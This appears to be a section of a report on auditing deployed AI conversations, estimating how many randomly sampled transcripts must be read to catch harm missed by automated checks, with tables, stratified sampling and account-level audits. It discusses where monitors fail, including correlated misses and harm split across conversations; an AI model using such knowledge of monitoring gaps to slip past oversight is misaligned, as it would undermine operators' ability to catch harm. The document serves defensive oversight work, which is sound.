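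### Auditing whole conversations at random

Planted tests cover only the kinds of harm the operator thought to include. To find others, an operator can choose conversations at random, whether or not the check flagged them, and have someone read them in full.

If a share p of conversations contains a missed harm, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so reading that many gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a missed harm, the operator must read about 300,000 for that chance.

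| Conversations with a missed harm | Number to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at four hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 million hours |

The reading times assume that every conversation is 60,000 tokens long. A 2,000-token conversation takes about eight minutes to read, but reading 300,000 of them would still take one person 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work.

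A small audit can still rule out common failures. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no missed harm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate of missed harm is below 1 in 1,000. It can't conclude that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and even that rate would mean 1,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

A language model can do the first reading, but it will miss some harm too. If it catches 71% of harmful conversations, as the model in the Roblox study did on the labelled sample, the audit needs about 420,000 conversations instead of 300,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would send about 4,200 harmless conversations to human reviewers. If the auditing model misses the same kinds of harm as the original check, the audit may find nothing however many conversations it covers.

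The operator can reduce the number of conversations it needs to sample by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose half of all missed harm occurs in the 2% of conversations that arrive in bulk. The rate of missed harm among those conversations is then 1 in 4,000, so sampling about 12,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a case. The operator still needs a random sample of the remaining 98% to check its assumption about where harm occurs.

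A single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. To estimate it within about 20%, the operator needs to find around 100 cases. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a case, that means reading about 10 million conversations.

Measuring activity that is split across conversations requires a different sample. A single transcript may give even a careful reader no reason for concern, so the operator has to choose accounts at random and read all of each account's conversations over some period. This takes more time per sample and intrudes more on users' privacy. A customer using EFS could arrange such an audit only if its own staff had readable copies of the conversations.
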